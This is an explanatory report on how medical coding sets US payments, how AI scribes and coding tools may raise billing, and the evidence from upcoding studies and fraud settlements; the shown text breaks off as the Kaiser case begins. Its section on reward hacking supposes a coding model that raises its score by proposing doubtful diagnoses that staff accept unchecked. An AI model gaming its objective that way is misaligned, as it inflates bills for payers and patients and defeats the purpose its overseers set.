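# When AI tools raise billing revenue instead of serving the care it is meant to pay for

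## How does a patient's visit become a payment, and where does AI enter?

Medical coding translates a patient's illnesses and treatment into standard codes, which an insurer or government program uses to work out what it owes. In the United States, these codes set the price of most clinic visits and hospital stays. They also help set what Medicare, the federal program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays the private plans that cover about half of its members. Since about 2023, hospitals and clinics have been buying AI software that drafts clinical notes and proposes codes. Higher-paying codes often follow, and payers (insurers and government programs), providers (clinicians and hospitals) and software vendors disagree about whether those codes are more accurate or only raise payments.

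The disagreement is possible because a billing code is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for something the payer cares about but cannot see. An insurer means to pay more for a patient who needs more care, but it receives a claim, which is an electronic form with codes on it. Whoever fills in the form has some influence over the price, and providers and insurers used that influence long before AI.

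### From the conversation to the claim

A 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure sees her family doctor for a routine check. They talk for fifteen minutes and the doctor renews two prescriptions. Until recently, the doctor would have typed up the visit, quite possibly in the evening, and picked one code for the visit and others for the diagnoses. The billing office would then have sent the claim.

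An ambient scribe drafts the visit note so the doctor doesn't have to type it. Speech-recognition software turns the recorded conversation into text, and a large language model turns the text into a structured note for the electronic health record. This description comes from *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology. The doctor should then correct the draft and sign it. The signed note is the evidence for the bill. A payer that questions the claim asks for the note, and usually has no other way to see what happened during the visit.

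Coding comes next, and vendors have been extending their scribes into it. PHTI reported in March 2025 that vendors were already promising to "optimize" visit levels and the diagnosis categories that feed insurers' risk scores with many of their products. Vendors have a commercial reason to do this, because Doximity, an online network for physicians, gives its scribe away, and plain transcription no longer sets a product apart. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, argue that vendors now compete on how well the note supports higher-complexity codes that still comply with the rules. When the claim arrives, the payer's software may pay it, refuse it, or pay it at a lower level than the provider billed, which is called downcoding.

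A hospital stay takes more steps to bill. Suppose a man of 78 breaks his hip, has surgery and goes home after five days. By then his record holds notes from many staff members, laboratory results, orders and a running list of his medical problems. Traditionally, a human coder reads all this after discharge and selects a principal diagnosis (the reason for the stay) and any secondary diagnoses. A program called a grouper then assigns the stay to a single payment category, and the hospital sends its claim.

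AI now acts at two points along that route. Ambient tools make the notes longer and more detailed. Coding AI then scans the expanded record, including laboratory results and the problem list, and proposes further billable diagnoses or combinations that indicate greater severity. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) describe the two tools as working in sequence, with the coding AI using text that the ambient tools produce. They wrote for Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes claims for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, who pay the resulting bills. But their account of the workflow is uncontroversial, and they grant that automation makes hospitals more productive.

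It is harder to tell how widely these tools are used than the publicity suggests. PHTI counted approximately 60 scribe products in use in March 2025 and could recall no technology that had spread so fast without a government mandate. Wennberg and colleagues cite two 2024 surveys of hospitals. In a federal survey, nearly 33 percent of US hospitals reported using some form of generative AI. In a survey that fall of 43 nonprofit respondents, 60 percent were testing or had fully deployed ambient listening, and 45 percent were testing or had fully deployed autonomous coding, in which software assigns the codes itself. The second sample is small, and its percentages combine pilots with full deployments, so they measure interest better than use.

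Both surveys also predate a year of wider adoption. UPMC, a large Pittsburgh health system, has since expanded the vendor Abridge's scribe to its whole enterprise, and in December 2025 Dai and colleagues described scribes as having moved from pilots to mainstream use at many large systems. But the health systems that advised PHTI typically had one group of clinicians who relied on the scribe heavily, another who used it for some visits, and a third who seldom used it or had given up, so a hospital that has adopted a scribe may still produce many of its notes without it.

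### What a clinic visit costs

The code for an office visit records its E/M ("evaluation and management") level. For patients the practice already knows, physicians mostly choose among four codes, from 99212 for the simplest visit to 99215 for the most complex. The level reflects either the difficulty of the medical decision-making or the time the clinician spent. Code 99214 requires a "moderate" level of decision-making or at least 30 minutes of the clinician's time on the day of the visit, according to the official wording in PayerPrice's *Medicare Fee Schedule Lookup*. Code 99213 requires a "low" level or 20 minutes.

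The 68-year-old's visit lasted only fifteen minutes, so its level depends on the doctor's decision-making, as recorded in the note. The coding rules base the level on the problems the doctor addressed, the data the doctor reviewed, and the risk of the treatment. Two of the three must reach a level for the visit to qualify. Prescribing a drug counts as moderate risk. One stable chronic illness counts as a low-level problem, but two count as moderate. The visit is therefore a 99213 if the note mentions only her diabetes, but a 99214 if it also records that the doctor assessed her blood pressure and renewed that prescription. A tired doctor might leave out the blood pressure care, which a scribe that captured the whole conversation would probably include. If the doctor did manage her blood pressure, the higher code is correct.

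Medicare prices each code in relative value units, or RVUs, a point scale meant to reflect the physician's work, the running costs of the practice and malpractice insurance. It multiplies the points by a conversion factor, which AAFP, the family physicians' academy, defines as the amount Medicare pays per RVU. For most physicians the 2026 factor is $33.4009, as ACC's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) reports. A 99213 in a doctor's office carries 2.85 RVUs and a 99214 carries 4.06, in the figures from AAO's *Comparison 2025 vs 2026 Office Based Medicare Payments* (2025), so the prices come out like this:

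- 99213: 2.85 × $33.4009 = $95.19
- 99214: 4.06 × $33.4009 = $135.61

Billing a visit one level higher adds $40.42 to the payment, an increase of 42 percent. Under Medicare's usual cost-sharing, the patient or her supplementary insurer owes a fifth of that increase. A physician who billed one visit a day one level higher, over 220 working days, would bring in about $8,900 more a year. The increase in the physician's fee is smaller where a hospital owns the clinic, because the hospital bills separately for the room and staff. In that setting, AAO (2026) lists physician fees of $57.45 and $84.50 for the two levels, a difference of $27.05.

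These prices apply until the end of December. On November 4, 2026, Medicare finalized an average payment cut of 2.31 percent for most physicians in 2027, mainly because a one-year raise from Congress expires (KFF, *Medicare Physician Payments*, 2026). *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the conversion factor will drop to $32.63. If the RVUs stay as they are, a practice that bills only 99213s will lose about $2.20 a visit, and could make up the loss by billing roughly one visit in eighteen as a 99214 instead. The cut therefore gives even a scrupulous practice a reason to look for complexity it has not been recording.

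### What a hospital stay costs

Medicare pays a single sum for most inpatient stays, whatever the hospital spends on the patient. The sum depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). There have been 768 DRGs since October 2026, down from 772, according to HFMA's *Healthcare Reimbursement*. Each DRG has a weight that represents the resources such stays typically use. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, derives the weights partly from the costs hospitals report to it, according to its *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page*.

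Many conditions have two or three DRGs, tiered by severity, and the tier depends on the patient's secondary diagnoses. Some of these count as a complication or comorbidity (CC), some as a major one (MCC), and most as neither. The man with the broken hip lost blood during surgery, which is common. If his hemoglobin fell far enough and a physician wrote down "acute posthemorrhagic anemia", the coder can add code D62, which is a CC. If nothing else in his record counts as a CC or an MCC, that code moves the whole stay into a higher-paid DRG. A second CC would not raise the payment further.

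For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the national base rates are $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital, as given in IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*. Together they come to $7,389.01, before adjustments for local wages and other circumstances. Every tenth of a point of weight is therefore worth about $739. With illustrative weights of 1.0 for the lower tier and 1.3 for the tier with a CC, the calculation runs:

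- without D62: 1.0 × $7,389.01 = $7,389
- with D62: 1.3 × $7,389.01 = $9,606

The code adds about $2,217 in this example, but the actual gap between tiers varies by condition. Commercial insurers also pay many hospitals by DRG, at negotiated prices, so the same code can bring the hospital more or less money depending on who insures the patient.

A higher tier is meant to pay for extra work, such as transfusions, monitoring and longer stays. But the grouper sorts the stay by the codes on the claim, so a secondary diagnosis can raise the tier even if the patient needed little treatment for it.

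### What an insurance plan receives for a member

In Medicare Advantage, Medicare instead pays a private plan a monthly sum for each member, and the plan pays for the member's care. If the sum were the same for everyone, plans would make the most money by avoiding sick people. Medicare therefore multiplies it by a risk score, an estimate of how much the member's care will cost compared with the average.

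The score is the sum of factors for recorded diseases and for characteristics such as age and sex, according to The Tuva Project, which publishes software for health data. Medicare sorts diagnoses into hierarchical condition categories, or HCCs, and only the most severe category within a family of related conditions counts. A 68-year-old woman who lives at home and is not on Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, starts with 0.330. Diabetes adds 0.166, according to a coding guide from Banner Health Network. High blood pressure adds nothing because the model has no payment category for it. The sentence that turned her office visit into a 99214 would not earn a Medicare Advantage plan any risk adjustment money.

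Suppose she belongs to such a plan and no doctor has recorded her diabetes for some time. In 2026 one does. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) supplies the numbers for working out what that is worth in 2027. The average person in traditional Medicare will cost a projected $1,297.74 a month. CMS divides raw risk scores by 1.079, to offset a general upward drift in scores, and then takes off 5.90 percent, because plans record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do. The diabetes code then adds:

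$1,297.74 × (0.166 ÷ 1.079) × (1 − 0.059) ≈ $188 a month

That is about $2,250 over the year. The figure is approximate because a real plan's base amount depends on the county and the plan's own bid. The money also arrives with a delay. Under the schedule sent to plans in *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (Rajan, 2026), diagnoses from visits in 2026 determine the final scores for 2027. A chronic illness that nobody records in a given year drops out of the calculation even though the patient still has it, so plans press doctors to document old conditions again every year.

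Adding more diabetes codes would not raise the plan's payment. AAFP notes that CMS has "constrained" the diabetes categories in the current version of the model, and Banner's guide lists the same weight, 0.166, for diabetes with and without complications. The previous version gave diabetes with chronic complications a weight of 0.302, according to HCC Buddy's *Risk Adjustment Model*, so a plan then had good reason to look for a complication in every diabetic member.

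Who receives the money depends on the contract. In fee-for-service, where the payer pays for each visit or procedure, revenue from a fuller note goes to the clinician or health system. In Medicare Advantage it goes to the plan, and Dai and colleagues point out that the provider gains only if its contract passes some of it on. The same diagnosis can raise payments in both systems. Norwood's *Calendar Year 2024 CMS HCC to CC/MCC Crosswalk* (2024), a lookup table for coders, lists sepsis from group A streptococcus as both an MCC, which can move a hospital stay into a higher-paying DRG, and an HCC, which raises a plan's risk score. At the current sepsis factor of 0.500, the formula above gives about $566 a month for the HCC.

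### Upcoding, under-coding and coding intensity

Public debate about medical coding tends to confuse upcoding, under-coding and coding intensity. Upcoding means coding for more severity or service than the patient's condition and care support, such as a D62 for a man whose blood count barely changed. Under-coding means leaving out true conditions or complexity that the rules would let a provider bill, such as the blood pressure missing from the note. Coding intensity is the number and severity of codes a given group of patients receives, whether or not the codes are right. Claims data directly show coding intensity, but not upcoding or under-coding.

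The relation between them is simple bookkeeping. For any condition,

patients coded = patients who have it − patients missed + patients coded wrongly.

Take a clinic where 30 patients carry a code for some illness, and a year after the arrival of an AI tool 40 do. At least three histories fit those totals:

| | Have the illness | Missed | Coded wrongly | Total coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40 | 12 | 2 | 30 |
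| After, if the tool catches omissions | 40 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| After, if the tool adds false codes | 40 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| After, if the patients are sicker | 54 | 16 | 2 | 40 |

The payer's bill is the same in all three cases. If the illness were diabetes and the patients belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan, Medicare would pay about $1,880 more a month in each case. The cases can also occur together, and the total could stay flat while false codes rise and true ones fall. To tell the cases apart, someone has to compare the codes with the patients' laboratory results, their treatment, or a recording of the visit.

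Providers have reason to expect that AI tools raise coding intensity by making records more complete. Dai and colleagues write that under-coding is common because busy clinicians omit longstanding conditions, understate the difficulty of their decisions and leave out detail that coding rules require. A tool that corrects these omissions will raise coding intensity without adding false codes. Payers can answer that they pay more whether or not the codes are accurate. PHTI, which is neither a payer nor a provider, expected AI scribes to support higher-level coding under existing incentives and warned that this might raise health spending even if the codes were accurate.

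### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, based on a 1975 observation by the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. This can happen to risk scores even when every diagnosis is true. Medicare's current factors rest on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, as Patil and Schmidt note in an analysis for Georgetown University. The factor for diabetes therefore reflects spending on patients whose doctors recorded the disease in 2018. If plans and clinics now search harder and find milder cases, the average patient with the code will need less care than those patients did, and Medicare will overpay.

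Reward hacking, a related idea from AI research, occurs when an AI system scores well on its measured objective in ways that defeat the objective's purpose. Suppose a vendor trains a coding model to maximize the number of proposed diagnoses that hospital staff accept. The model could raise its score by finding illnesses that doctors had overlooked or by proposing doubtful diagnoses of a kind that staff tend to accept with little scrutiny, and the score alone would not distinguish the two. Goodhart's law applies to any measure under pressure, including one that only people try to raise, whereas reward hacking requires an AI system trained or set to work on a score.

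## Did billing follow incentives before AI tools arrived?

Hospitals and insurers changed their coding in response to payment rules decades before AI tools arrived. Severity on claims can also rise because patients grow older and sicker, so economists have looked for cases in which the price of a code changed but the patients did not, or in which similar patients were billed under different incentives.

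### Hospital diagnoses and recorded birth weights

Medicare has several DRGs for pneumonia and other respiratory infections, and in the 1990s the most expensive one brought a hospital about $2,000 more per case. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner tracked the share of these patients whom hospitals placed in that DRG. Between 1989 and 1996, the share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership. After 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity made the code risky, the share fell significantly. A hospital that changes ownership may also attract different patients, so the ownership comparison is not conclusive. But changes in how sick patients were are unlikely to explain both the larger rise at for-profit hospitals and the fall after the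 lawsuits. There was also some evidence that non-profits in markets with many for-profit hospitals upcoded almost as often as their competitors.

A 1988 Medicare reform allowed a cleaner test. DRG prices normally follow hospitals' costs, so a price increase may coincide with a real change in treatment, but this reform sharply altered the prices of 43 percent of Medicare admissions for reasons other than cost. A hospital facing a higher price for a diagnosis could admit more such patients, treat them more intensively, or move existing patients into the better-paid code. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) found that hospitals mostly moved existing patients into better-paid codes, and that for-profit hospitals did so most. There was little sign of extra admissions, or of more intensive or better care, in the diagnoses whose prices had risen. The working-paper version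 estimated the extra revenue at $330 million to $425 million a year.

Birth weight is read off a scale, so it leaves less room for honest disagreement than a diagnosis does. Since 2003, Germany has paid hospitals for premature babies partly by birth weight, and the payment jumps at eight thresholds. If a threshold lies at 1,500 grams, a baby recorded at 1,490 grams earns the hospital more than one recorded at 1,510. Nobody can check the recorded weight afterwards, because newborns lose about 5 percent of their weight in the first few days. In *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (2015), Jürges and Köberlein found that recorded weights had moved from just above the thresholds to just below them, a pattern with no medical explanation. Their earlier working paper, *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat* (2013), estimated that hospitals had upcoded at least 12,000 infants and gained more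 than 100 million euros, or roughly 8,000 euros per infant.

Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann studied all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that newborns with recorded weights below a threshold received neither more nor better care.

### The $14.6 billion estimate

More recent American data cover far more diagnoses but have no such sharp thresholds. Between 2011 and 2019, hospital stays at the top severity level in five states rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents, or 41 percent. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, estimated how much of this growth came from changes in the patients. For each family of DRGs, they used data from a base year to fit a model that predicted whether a stay would be coded at the top level. The predictors included the patient's age, sex, insurer and earlier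 illnesses, the length of the stay, and the hospital. They then applied the model to later patients to estimate how hospitals would have coded them in the base year.

The model predicted 19.4 top-tier stays per 1,000 residents in 2019, an increase of 13 percent. The actual rate was 4.8 stays per 1,000 higher, and the data did not explain this difference, which made up about two-thirds of the growth. Assuming each of these additional stays had moved up one tier, they raised payment weights by 1.7 percent. Applied to national spending, that comes to $14.6 billion in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare.

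Crespin and colleagues use "upcoding" for any systematic shift toward higher severity, even an accurate one, so their figure measures coding intensity. They call this figure an upper bound because billing data omit much of what a chart shows about a patient. According to Audacy, the American Hospital Association replied that several trends had probably contributed to the increase in high-intensity stays and that the study covered only five states. The second objection has some merit, because the unexplained increase was 3.6 percent of stays in New York and 14.5 percent in Washington State, and a different five states could have produced a noticeably different national total.

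The result also depends heavily on length of stay, which held at an average of 4.9 days while coded severity rose. If hospitals had learned to treat very sick patients faster, the model would have classified those patients as healthier than they were. Crespin and colleagues tested for this by letting the effect of length of stay vary with a hospital's technology and quality, and the result barely changed.

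Use of individual codes changed quickly. The share of heart failure stays with a code for acute on chronic diastolic heart failure rose from 2.7 percent in 2016 to 20.6 percent in 2019. That code specifies the type of failure and raises the tier. Patients' heart conditions did not change that much in three years, but federal guidance issued for 2017 had explained how to use those codes, so part of the increase may reflect overdue improvements in coding precision.

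The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission reported that the share of hospital stays in the two highest of four severity levels also rose in that state, from 28 percent in 2013 to 43 percent in 2021, or 41 percent without COVID-19 cases. Other indicators of how sick patients were did not rise as much (Massachusetts HPC, 2023).

### Diagnoses in private Medicare plans

Private Medicare Advantage plans earn more for recording another diagnosis, while most doctors in traditional Medicare do not, so comparing the two programs can help show whether coding follows incentives. But different people choose each program, so *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) looked at whole local populations as private plans gained market share. Switching programs does not make a person sicker, so the average risk score across both programs should stay the same unless the plans code differently.

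Suppose everyone in a county would have a risk score of 1.00 in traditional Medicare, and private plans code 10 percent higher. If the share of residents in private plans grew from 30 to 50 percent, the county's average score would rise from 1.03 to 1.05, even though nobody's health had changed. Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans generate risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The gap was wider where insurers and providers belonged to the same organization and so shared the revenue from extra diagnoses.

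Other studies have found similar results with different methods. *Coding Intensity Variation in Medicare Advantage* (Curto, Politzer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that average coding inflation was 8.4 percent in 2014. It uses death rates as a sign of true health and accounts for the possibility that healthier or sicker people favor particular plans. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual review by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes a study by Meyers and colleagues of doctors who joined corporate primary care practices. These practices often receive a share of the plan's revenue. The doctors' patients had risk scores that rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five, but the patients did not use correspondingly more care, and risk scores built from their prescriptions did not rise.

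Plans find many of the extra diagnoses outside ordinary treatment. In a health risk assessment, HHS OIG explains, a professional collects information about a member's health, risks and daily activities, either at an annual wellness visit or in the member's home. In a chart review, the plan searches existing records for diagnoses that doctors did not put on their claims. Jacobs, a health economist at Johns Hopkins, found that chart reviews and home assessments together raised members' risk scores by 7.4 percent in 2021, as reported in Payer Perspectives' *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question*.

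The Inspector General of the federal health department (HHS OIG) looked for diagnoses that appeared in a member's 2022 records only on an assessment or a linked chart review. Those diagnoses brought Medicare Advantage plans about $7.5 billion in 2023 for 1.7 million people, or about $4,400 per person, according to *OIG Issues Report Finding that Medicare Advantage Insurers Received Billions for Diagnoses* by the law firm King & Spalding. Home visits accounted for more than half of the money, but published accounts differ on the amount. King & Spalding gives $4.8 billion, while Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare Advantage plans received billions from Medicare for home visits* gives $4.2 billion.

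A diagnosis that appears once and leads to no treatment may be false, or it may be true but neglected or too mild to treat. UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has defended its home visits with a report that medical records support the diagnoses. Jacobs considers that irrelevant and asks, "What, then, is a diagnosis worth if it never leads to care?" The objection is sound for a payment formula, which uses the diagnosis only as a proxy for the care a patient needs.

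Audits that check diagnoses against medical records come closer to showing error. In September 2026, the Inspector General reported that HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin had frequently exaggerated their members' health needs, costing Medicare almost $180 million over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

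AI was already part of this search before ambient scribes became common. MedPAC notes that some plans and vendors appear to use it to pick the charts most likely to produce revenue. MedPAC cites 2020 material from Optum, UnitedHealth's services arm, and from Blue Health Intelligence, whose 2026 report criticizes hospitals' use of coding AI. MedPAC estimates that chart reviews and health risk assessments together brought plans $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the extra coding in Medicare Advantage.

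### MedPAC's $76 billion and its critics

MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14 percent, more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Diagnosis coding adds $22 billion. Favorable selection adds another $57 billion, because people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. Without these two effects, the plans would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than the traditional program.

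To estimate the coding part, MedPAC compares people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status in the two programs, and assumes that they are equally sick on average. It counts any remaining gap in risk scores as coding intensity. For 2026 that gap is a projected 10 percent. Medicare's 5.9 percent cut to plans' scores leaves

1.10 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.035,

or about 4 percent after MedPAC's rounding.

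The assumption of equal sickness could be wrong. If private plans attract sicker people in ways that age, sex and the other traits miss, MedPAC will count real illness as coding. Its analysts added more variables and found little change. Laboratory evidence also mostly supports the assumption. MedPAC cites a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory data and found no more obesity or chronic kidney disease in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, although it did find more diabetes. But another study found that the diagnoses plans submitted for payment included obesity 96 percent more often than in traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often.

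Insurers have attacked MedPAC's estimate on several grounds, including a misleading comparison with a lower figure from CMS officials. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, contrasted MedPAC's 10 percent estimate of coding intensity with the officials' "just 1.5-2%". The officials recalculated scores from 2022 diagnoses with Medicare's newer risk model, V28, which removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that plans could easily exploit, and their figure is what remains after the 5.9 percent cut. *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), a USC Schaeffer Center paper co-written by a former vice chair of MedPAC, reports that CMS and MedPAC both arrived at about 10 percent for 2022 under the old model.

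The comparable MedPAC figure for 2026 is therefore 4 percent, which, unlike the officials' figure, allows for some growth in coding since 2022. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, point out that the officials' figure is based on the assumption that insurers do not adapt to the new model, so it probably overstates how much the model will save. The new model appears to have removed much of the problem, but no one yet knows how much of it will return as plans adapt.

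The dispute has since moved to favorable selection. *HLC Statement* (2026), from the Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry coalition, accepts that MedPAC has made its coding estimate more accurate but calls the selection adjustment misleading. MedPAC bases that adjustment on people who switched out of traditional Medicare, because it can see their earlier spending. The council objects that this leaves out 62 percent of private plans' members. MedPAC answers that two recent studies of people who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible found even stronger selection.

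Insurers also say that MedPAC ignores the value of members' benefits, such as dental care and lower cost-sharing. MedPAC agrees that the extra money helps pay for these benefits, but its estimate is of the program's cost to the government. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which also works for Congress, projects a smaller difference of 5 to 10 percent. The total therefore remains uncertain by tens of billions of dollars a year. The finding that private plans record more diagnoses for similar people is much firmer, and CMS officials and MedPAC agree on it.

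### Electronic health records

Electronic health records are the closest precedent for AI scribes. They replaced paper charts with templates, copied text and prompts, which make it easier to produce a fuller note. Crespin and colleagues note that the share of hospitals with certified systems rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 96 percent in 2019. Top-severity stays multiplied during the same years, but hospitals also switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in that period, so the timing alone cannot separate the effect of electronic records from that of the new codes.

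Studies disagree about whether adopting electronic records raised hospital billing. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) found that Medicare billing grew at similar rates in hospitals that had recently adopted electronic records and hospitals that had not. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016) used Medicare's 2007 reform, which introduced the present severity tiers. Hospitals with electronic records did not raise their coding more where the new tiers paid more, as they would have been expected to if they were deliberately inflating bills. They did report greater severity for medical patients relative to surgical patients, likely because complete coding takes more work for medical patients and electronic records reduced that work. Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) also linked electronic records to higher reported complexity, and found that Medicare's recovery audits reduced the effect.

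Differences in study design probably explain much of the disagreement. An average over all of a hospital's stays can hide an increase among medical patients. Hospitals without electronic records also had an incentive to code more fully after 2007 and could hire people to do it, so comparing them with hospitals that had electronic records measures only what the software added to an industry-wide rise. A study of recent adopters covers a period when staff are still learning the system. Crespin and colleagues seem right to conclude that electronic records are associated with more recorded diagnoses and complexity but that their effect on upcoding remains unclear.

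### What a cheaper coding tool should change

If electronic records raised coding by saving effort, AI tools could do the same without anyone intending to overbill. Chart review shows why. A plan gains from reviewing a chart when

chance of finding a new diagnosis × payment for it > cost of the review.

MedPAC puts the average payment for one of the 20 most common diagnosis categories at about $3,400 a year. If a nurse's chart review costs $34, an illustrative figure, the plan profits from reviewing any chart with more than a 1 percent chance of yielding such a diagnosis. If software cuts the cost to $3.40, any chance above 0.1 percent is enough. The plan will then search the records of many patients whose doctors have missed very little.

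That changes the mix of correct and wrong diagnoses the software proposes, even if it is no less accurate than the nurse. Suppose either one wrongly proposes a diagnosis in about 1 chart out of 100. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a missing diagnosis, a review would add 100 true diagnoses and about 10 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 have one, it would add 10 true diagnoses and about 10 false ones, so about half of the new codes would be wrong. Each wrong code would pay as much as a correct one unless somebody rejected it.

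The older studies also suggest that codes should rise most where a few words can move a patient across a payment boundary and are hard to check later, as with the German birth weights. The increase should be larger where the organization that writes the note also keeps the revenue, and smaller where a wrong code carries a real penalty. Treatment should change much less than the codes. Comparisons between hospitals with and without the AI tool may miss part of the increase in codes, because hospitals without AI will keep hiring coders and consultants.

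The speed at which AI tools could change billing is the hardest part to predict from the past. Hospitals took three years to increase their use of that one heart failure code from under 3 percent of heart failure stays to more than 20 percent, but a vendor can change what its software proposes at every client hospital with a single update.

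## What have investigators found about software built to raise payments?

Claims data can show that billing codes were used more when they paid more, but not what the people who designed the software or ran the coding programs intended. Investigators can sometimes find out by demanding emails, contracts and sworn testimony. But they pursue cases that already look bad, and most defendants settle without admitting anything, so investigators' files are better evidence of how a tool comes to be used to raise revenue than of how often this happens.

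### A prescribing alert that a drug maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave tens of thousands of clinicians free software for electronic health records. It earned money partly from drug companies, which paid it to build alerts that suggested a test or treatment during a visit. According to the criminal charges in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), the company and one opioid maker initially discussed screening patients for a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and designed an alert to sell extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive and suitable for few patients.

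In one version of their model, Practice Fusion's sales staff estimated that the sponsor would gain 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in opioid revenue from the alert. They presented these figures in person after one employee wrote, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal." Under the contract, the alert was supposed to follow national guidelines and not promote the sponsor's products, but a summary that circulated inside both companies listed more prescriptions for those products as the primary goal.

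The sponsor's marketing staff helped choose the alert's logic, its pain questionnaire and its treatment options. The finished tool first prompted the clinician to record a pain score. If the patient had chronic pain or repeatedly scored four or more out of ten, the tool suggested a longer questionnaire. It then asked for a treatment plan and offered a menu that listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy and ordinary painkillers. While the companies were designing the alert, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and to start any opioid treatment with immediate-release drugs. Staff at both companies read this advice but left it out of the alert.

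The doctor could still choose any treatment, and a reviewer who looked only at the screen might have taken each of these prompts for a reasonable aid to pain management.

The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times, according to the Department of Justice (2020). Clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, and prosecutors attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to it. They did not say how similar the two groups were, so the size of the effect is less certain than the intent. Practice Fusion's own analysis found that patients on extended-release opioids were the least likely to report that their pain had eased. The companies' public presentation omitted this finding and reported that the share of care plans listing opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1 to 20.2 percent,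 without giving the number of opioid prescriptions doctors wrote.

The sponsor paid about $959,700. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors postpone a case while the company meets certain conditions. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations, which the company did not admit, about thirteen other sponsored alerts. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later told the Department of Justice that it had paid Practice Fusion to promote Purdue's opioids, and pleaded guilty to conspiring with the company.

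The alert followed fixed rules and targeted prescriptions rather than billing codes, although Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) presented the case as a warning about AI. The case is still the clearest proven example of a company building a paying customer's sales target into a tool that doctors took for medical advice.

### Looking for missing diagnoses but not for wrong ones

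The Medicare Advantage cases are directly about the diagnoses that plans submit for payment. A chart review may find diagnoses the plan had not submitted, which earn it money. It may also find that the charts do not support some diagnoses the plan did submit, and the plan then owes money back.

In March 2026, the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to resolve False Claims Act allegations. The Department of Justice alleged in *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that Aetna paid human coders to list every condition that patients' charts supported for payment year 2015, then submitted the diagnoses they added but did not withdraw earlier ones they could not substantiate.

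A simple example shows what this is worth. Suppose coders find 60 missing diagnoses and 40 unsupported ones, each worth $3,400 a year, which is MedPAC's average for common categories. The plan's gain is then:

- correcting both kinds of error: (60 − 40) × $3,400 = $68,000
- adding the missing diagnoses only: 60 × $3,400 = $204,000

Even if all 60 additions are true, the plan would still be keeping $136,000 for diagnoses that its own reviewers could not find in the charts. An auditor who checked only the new codes would miss this.

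The Aetna settlement also covered morbid obesity diagnoses from 2018 to 2023 in people whose recorded body mass index did not fit the diagnosis. HMP Global Learning Network puts this part at $11.5 million. It arose from a lawsuit by a former Aetna coding auditor. A coding program could easily compare a diagnosis with the body mass index in the same record.

CVS Health, which owns Aetna, settled without admitting liability, as DistilINFO's *CVS Pays $118M Over Medicare Advantage Fraud* (2026) reports. Aetna also refused to sign a corporate integrity agreement, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Such agreements usually bring several years of outside review.

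Kaiser Permanente's case involved more software and more money. Kaiser combines health plans with the medical groups that treat their members. In the largest settlement of its kind, five Kaiser affiliates, including three medical groups, agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

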